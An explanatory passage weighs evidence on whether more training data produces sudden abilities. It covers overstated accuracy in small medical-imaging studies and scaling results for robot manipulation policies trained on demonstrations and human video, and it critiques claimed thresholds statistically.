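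These results could arise even if training on more patients doesn't make a model worse, because each study tests its model on different people, and small studies usually have few people to test it on. Suppose a method is correct for 65% of patients. In a test on 20 people, it has about a 12% chance of scoring 80% or more. In a test on 200 people, the chance is less than 1 in 100,000. If 100 teams each tested the method on 20 people and published only scores of 80% or more, about 12 papers would appear, all overstating its accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. Large studies would report close to 65%, so accuracy would seem to fall as studies grew.

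Mistakes in the analysis can inflate the results further. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a review of another field with many small studies, found that researchers often used everyone's data to choose the most useful measurements before setting some people aside for testing. This favours measurements that happened to work for the people in the test.

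Schnack and Kahn have another explanation. A small study can recruit similar patients from one area, while a large one has to accept a wider range of patients and often uses several scanners. The small study's high accuracy may be real for its own patients but not hold for others, as happened when the Vancouver eye networks were tested on photographs from China. This explanation doesn't require biased publication or faulty analysis, though those may also contribute. In either case, the small study's score overestimates how well the method would work in ordinary clinics.

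The best evidence that more data does not itself reduce accuracy comes from adding people within one study, where the patients and the test stay much the same. Schnack and Kahn note that accuracy rises with the number of people within schizophrenia studies, and it also rose in both sets of UK Biobank results.

Large tests also show how far off the small ones may have been. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* describes a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to identify people with depression from brain scans, using data from 2,240 people. On a large, separate test set, their accuracy was between 60% and 65%.

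## Robots trained on growing collections of demonstrations

Robot developers have to make most of their training data themselves, whereas medical researchers can build large collections from the X-rays and scans that hospitals already take. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out that language models learned from trillions of words people had already put online, but no comparable record exists of how people handle objects. Robotics collections have become large only since about 2024, so this test of whether more data brings new abilities is still in progress.

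A robot can learn a task by imitation. For example, a person pours from a bottle while a camera and sensors record the scene and the movements. A network learns from these recordings to predict the next short sequence of movements from the latest images. To pour by itself, the robot carries out the predicted movements, takes new images and makes a new prediction. Roboticists call the trained network a policy.

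The most accurate way to record demonstrations is to steer a real robot by remote control, but this occupies an expensive machine. Videos of people are plentiful but don't record the movements directly, and a human hand differs from a robot's. A person can instead use a hand-held gripper with a camera, which doesn't require a robot, can be carried into any kitchen, and moves much like the robot's own gripper.

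### Pouring water in 32 places

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) used such grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. They concentrated on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad.

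For each task, the researchers collected about 110 usable demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in each place. They trained policies on demonstrations from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task without knowing which policy was running, and a perfect performance counts as 1.

The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of places, n. For the mouse task, the published scores give:

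1 − score = 1.26 / n^0.68

Each doubling of the number of places removes a little over a third of the shortfall from a perfect score. The formula fails when there is only one place, giving a score below zero, and six dataset sizes were too few to estimate the error that would remain with unlimited data. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, but they did not test this.

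The pouring scores are less regular. They rose from 0.16 with two places to 0.59 with four, then only to 0.63 with eight. The researchers made one random choice of places at each size, so the jump from two to four may have happened because the two added places were unusually helpful. The mouse task scores show no similar jump.

They also varied the number of demonstrations in each place, so their results can separate the effect of volume from that of diversity. Every policy in this table learned from about 450 demonstrations.

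| Places | Demonstrations in each | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The mouse score more than doubled when the same number of demonstrations was spread over more places. Adding demonstrations without adding places soon stopped helping. In a separate experiment with 16 places and 64 sets of objects, going from 800 to 6,400 demonstrations lowered both scores slightly.

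Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. Four people followed this recipe for two further tasks and collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight unseen places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding a towel and 90% at unplugging a charger. The success rates were 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. Some places had lower rates, and in one of the eight, pouring succeeded only 40% of the time.

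A policy that works in most rooms it has never seen is new in a practical sense, and the smooth mouse curve fits the *crossing a useful level* reading. But the policies also relied on other data, since they started from a network already trained on ordinary images with the DINOv2 method. Without that pretraining, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Policies with more demonstrations also trained for up to ten times as many steps, although the plateau shows that extra steps alone did not produce the gains.

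### Small models that stop learning

Companies have since built far larger collections that cover many tasks. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI described a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, recorded with wearable devices. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* compares versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest stopped improving at predicting movements in a task missing from its training data, while the larger two kept improving. Generalist calls the stalling "ossification" and the difference between the models a "phase transition".

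This comparison varied model size and computation, so it can't show that a certain amount of data brings a new ability. It is also weak evidence for a transition between model sizes, because it included no models between 1 and 6 billion parameters. The Chinchilla formula predicts a similar result without a transition, since extra data can't reduce the part of the error that comes from a model being too small.

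In another experiment, Generalist pretrained models on different-sized parts of the collection, then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. Prediction error fell on all 16 as pretraining data grew. For a given set of tasks, the error followed a power law in the number of recorded movement sequences, with no threshold. Unlike the scaling laws for language models, Generalist's formula implies that error would approach zero with enough data. But no model could predict every movement, because people fold the same shirt in different ways.

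Prediction error is an imperfect guide to what a robot can do. Lin and colleagues found that one way of training their pouring policy gave a lower error than another (0.0049 compared with 0.006) but a worse score on the real robot (0.72 compared with 0.90). Generalist also tested real robots, in blind comparisons, and more pretraining data raised their success rates.

Generalist also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume. As evidence, it compares eight pretraining collections, across which prediction error on dexterous tasks varied by less than 5%. It doesn't give the collections' sizes, so the comparison doesn't show whether diversity matters more than volume.

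The company reported larger changes in 2026. It trained its next model, GEN-1, on more than half a million hours of data, and the model needed about an hour of robot data for each new task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist describes this as crossing the threshold of commercial usefulness. A factory may well be able to use a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts, but not one that fails every third time. But besides more data, GEN-1 also had more computation, better pretraining, practice by trial and error, and a new way of producing movements.

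In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* claimed a new kind of ability, in which the model watches one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and then does the task without further training. Its average success rate across ten simple tasks was 59%, and 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations. Generalist had not trained the model to learn this way, much as GPT-3's developers had not trained it specifically to learn from examples in a prompt.

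Generalist says that learning a new task takes negligible effort "past a certain threshold of pretraining", but doesn't say where the threshold lies or compare models trained on different amounts of data. Its account of the model's development suggests a gradual change. As pretraining continued, the number of training steps the model needed to learn a task fell from hundreds to tens, then to one. The model's design and training method also changed over the same months.

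### When videos of people begin to help

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, has better evidence of a threshold. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn from videos of people without special techniques for matching human hands to robot grippers. They used the company's π0.5 model, which was trained first on images and text, then on robot movements.

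The researchers prepared six versions of the model with different amounts of robot pretraining. One had none, four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of places and tasks, and the sixth also had data from other kinds of robot. The researchers then fine-tuned each version twice, once with only robot demonstrations of related tasks and once with a few hours of human video added. Each test required something that only the videos showed. The table gives results for the full π0.5 model.

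| Test | Shown only in the videos | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | the idea of sorting | 57% | 78% |

Human video did not help the versions with 0% or 25% of the robot pretraining, but it clearly helped those with 75% or more. In egg sorting, more robot pretraining alone soon stopped improving performance, but it greatly increased the benefit of adding human video. Kareer and colleagues conclude that transfer emerges past a "critical threshold" of diversity.

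The number of trials is small for locating a threshold. Each policy made 20 to 40 attempts, and the spice and dresser tests count each attempt as a success or a failure. With so few attempts, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of 11 to 16 points, so a real gain of ten points at the 25% level could easily have gone unnoticed. A gradual rise in the benefit would look much like a threshold in these results.

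Model size stayed fixed, but the diversity and volume of the robot data probably grew together, because covering more places and tasks takes more recordings. Physical Intelligence credits both. Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, kept the total number of prompts fixed when they found that small networks change method as tasks become more varied.

Kareer and colleagues found some evidence of a change inside the model when they mapped its internal representations of human and robot recordings in two dimensions. The two kinds of recording formed separate groups without robot pretraining, but increasingly overlapped as pretraining increased. This suggests that the model had begun to represent the actions of a human hand and a gripper as the same. The researchers didn't test whether altering the representations removed the benefit, so the overlap may accompany the transfer without causing it.

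In three of the four tests, the videos of people mainly reduced the robots' errors of judgement, such as putting an object in the wrong place. On the spice rack, these errors fell from 39% to 6%, while failures of dexterity fell only from 29% to 23%. In egg sorting, the fourth test, most of the improvement was in careful handling.

### Hours, places and tasks

Other teams have since found that human video can help with much less varied robot data. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to put objects in a basket using 300 robot demonstrations. Its success rate with new objects rose from 10% to 60% when they added human demonstrations with those objects. Their model had learned to predict upcoming video as well as movements, and they had matched the human demonstrations closely to the robot's task. The diversity that Kareer and colleagues found necessary may therefore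 be required by their method rather than by learning from people in general.

Sun and colleagues also separated the effect of more hours from the effect of more varied tasks. They used human recordings of 500 common tasks and increased the total from 1,000 to 4,000 hours. The score for handling unfamiliar conditions rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 100, and the score for long tasks rose from 12.0 to 16.2. When they expanded the data to 6,000 tasks and 12,000 hours, the scores were 7.0 and 16.2, and the robot became less precise. With equal hours, adding recordings of the same tasks led to better results on several measures than adding new kinds of task.

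This may not contradict Lin and colleagues, who varied places and objects within a single task. More hours of a common task may also include new rooms, objects and people, and so can add the kind of diversity that helped with pouring. Rare tasks add a different kind of diversity, which may not help a robot much when it is tested on common tasks.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of human video from about 18 to 1,850 hours while keeping robot data and training length fixed. For two kinds of model, errors in predicting the position of a real robot's wrist fell steadily, by about a fifth overall. Predictions of finger movements did not improve consistently. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. With 240 attempts each, neither rise is clearly larger than chance could produce.

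Variety had a much larger effect. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of sources with a similar amount of video from a single source, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from collections of 10 to 3,000 hours. The step from 500 to 3,000 hours added many examples of familiar movements but few new movements, and the paper warns that adding data in this way doesn't necessarily improve results.

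Larger collections have continued to help. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that prediction error fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours of human video. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that the completion score on real tasks rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

### A key that turned at a million hours

The best candidate for a sharp jump comes from the largest collection. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model trained on over a million hours of first-person video, and said that robot performance improves smoothly with every added hour. According to gmagazine, the smaller training sets were subsets of the larger ones with the same mix of sources, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of data volume. The results in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* include one that is far from smooth.

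| Hours of video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning the key of a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

The model's prediction error does not indicate this, because it falls in proportion to D^(−0.018), so ten times more video reduces it by only about 4%. If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks and each task counts equally, the key alone accounts for more than six of the eight points gained in the last step, and the other 13 tasks would have improved by less than two points each on average.

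*The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested peg insertion, stacking and ball rolling, and found that the amount of data needed rises steeply with the precision required, so it is not surprising that using a key should take more data than most tasks. But on each task tested, the failure rate fell as a power law, with no sudden drop. For the lockbox to follow such a law, its failure rate would have to fall from nearly 100% to 10% with ten times more video, which requires an exponent of about 1. The exponent was 0.68 for Lin and colleagues' mouse task, where the number of places grew.

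The ability could still be improving steeply but continuously, because the last two collections differ tenfold in size and the test gives no credit for nearly turning the key. A robot trained on 100,000 hours with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten attempts in a row about 10% of the time. Training several models on 200,000 and 500,000 hours, and measuring how far each one gets with the key, would show whether the ability appears suddenly.
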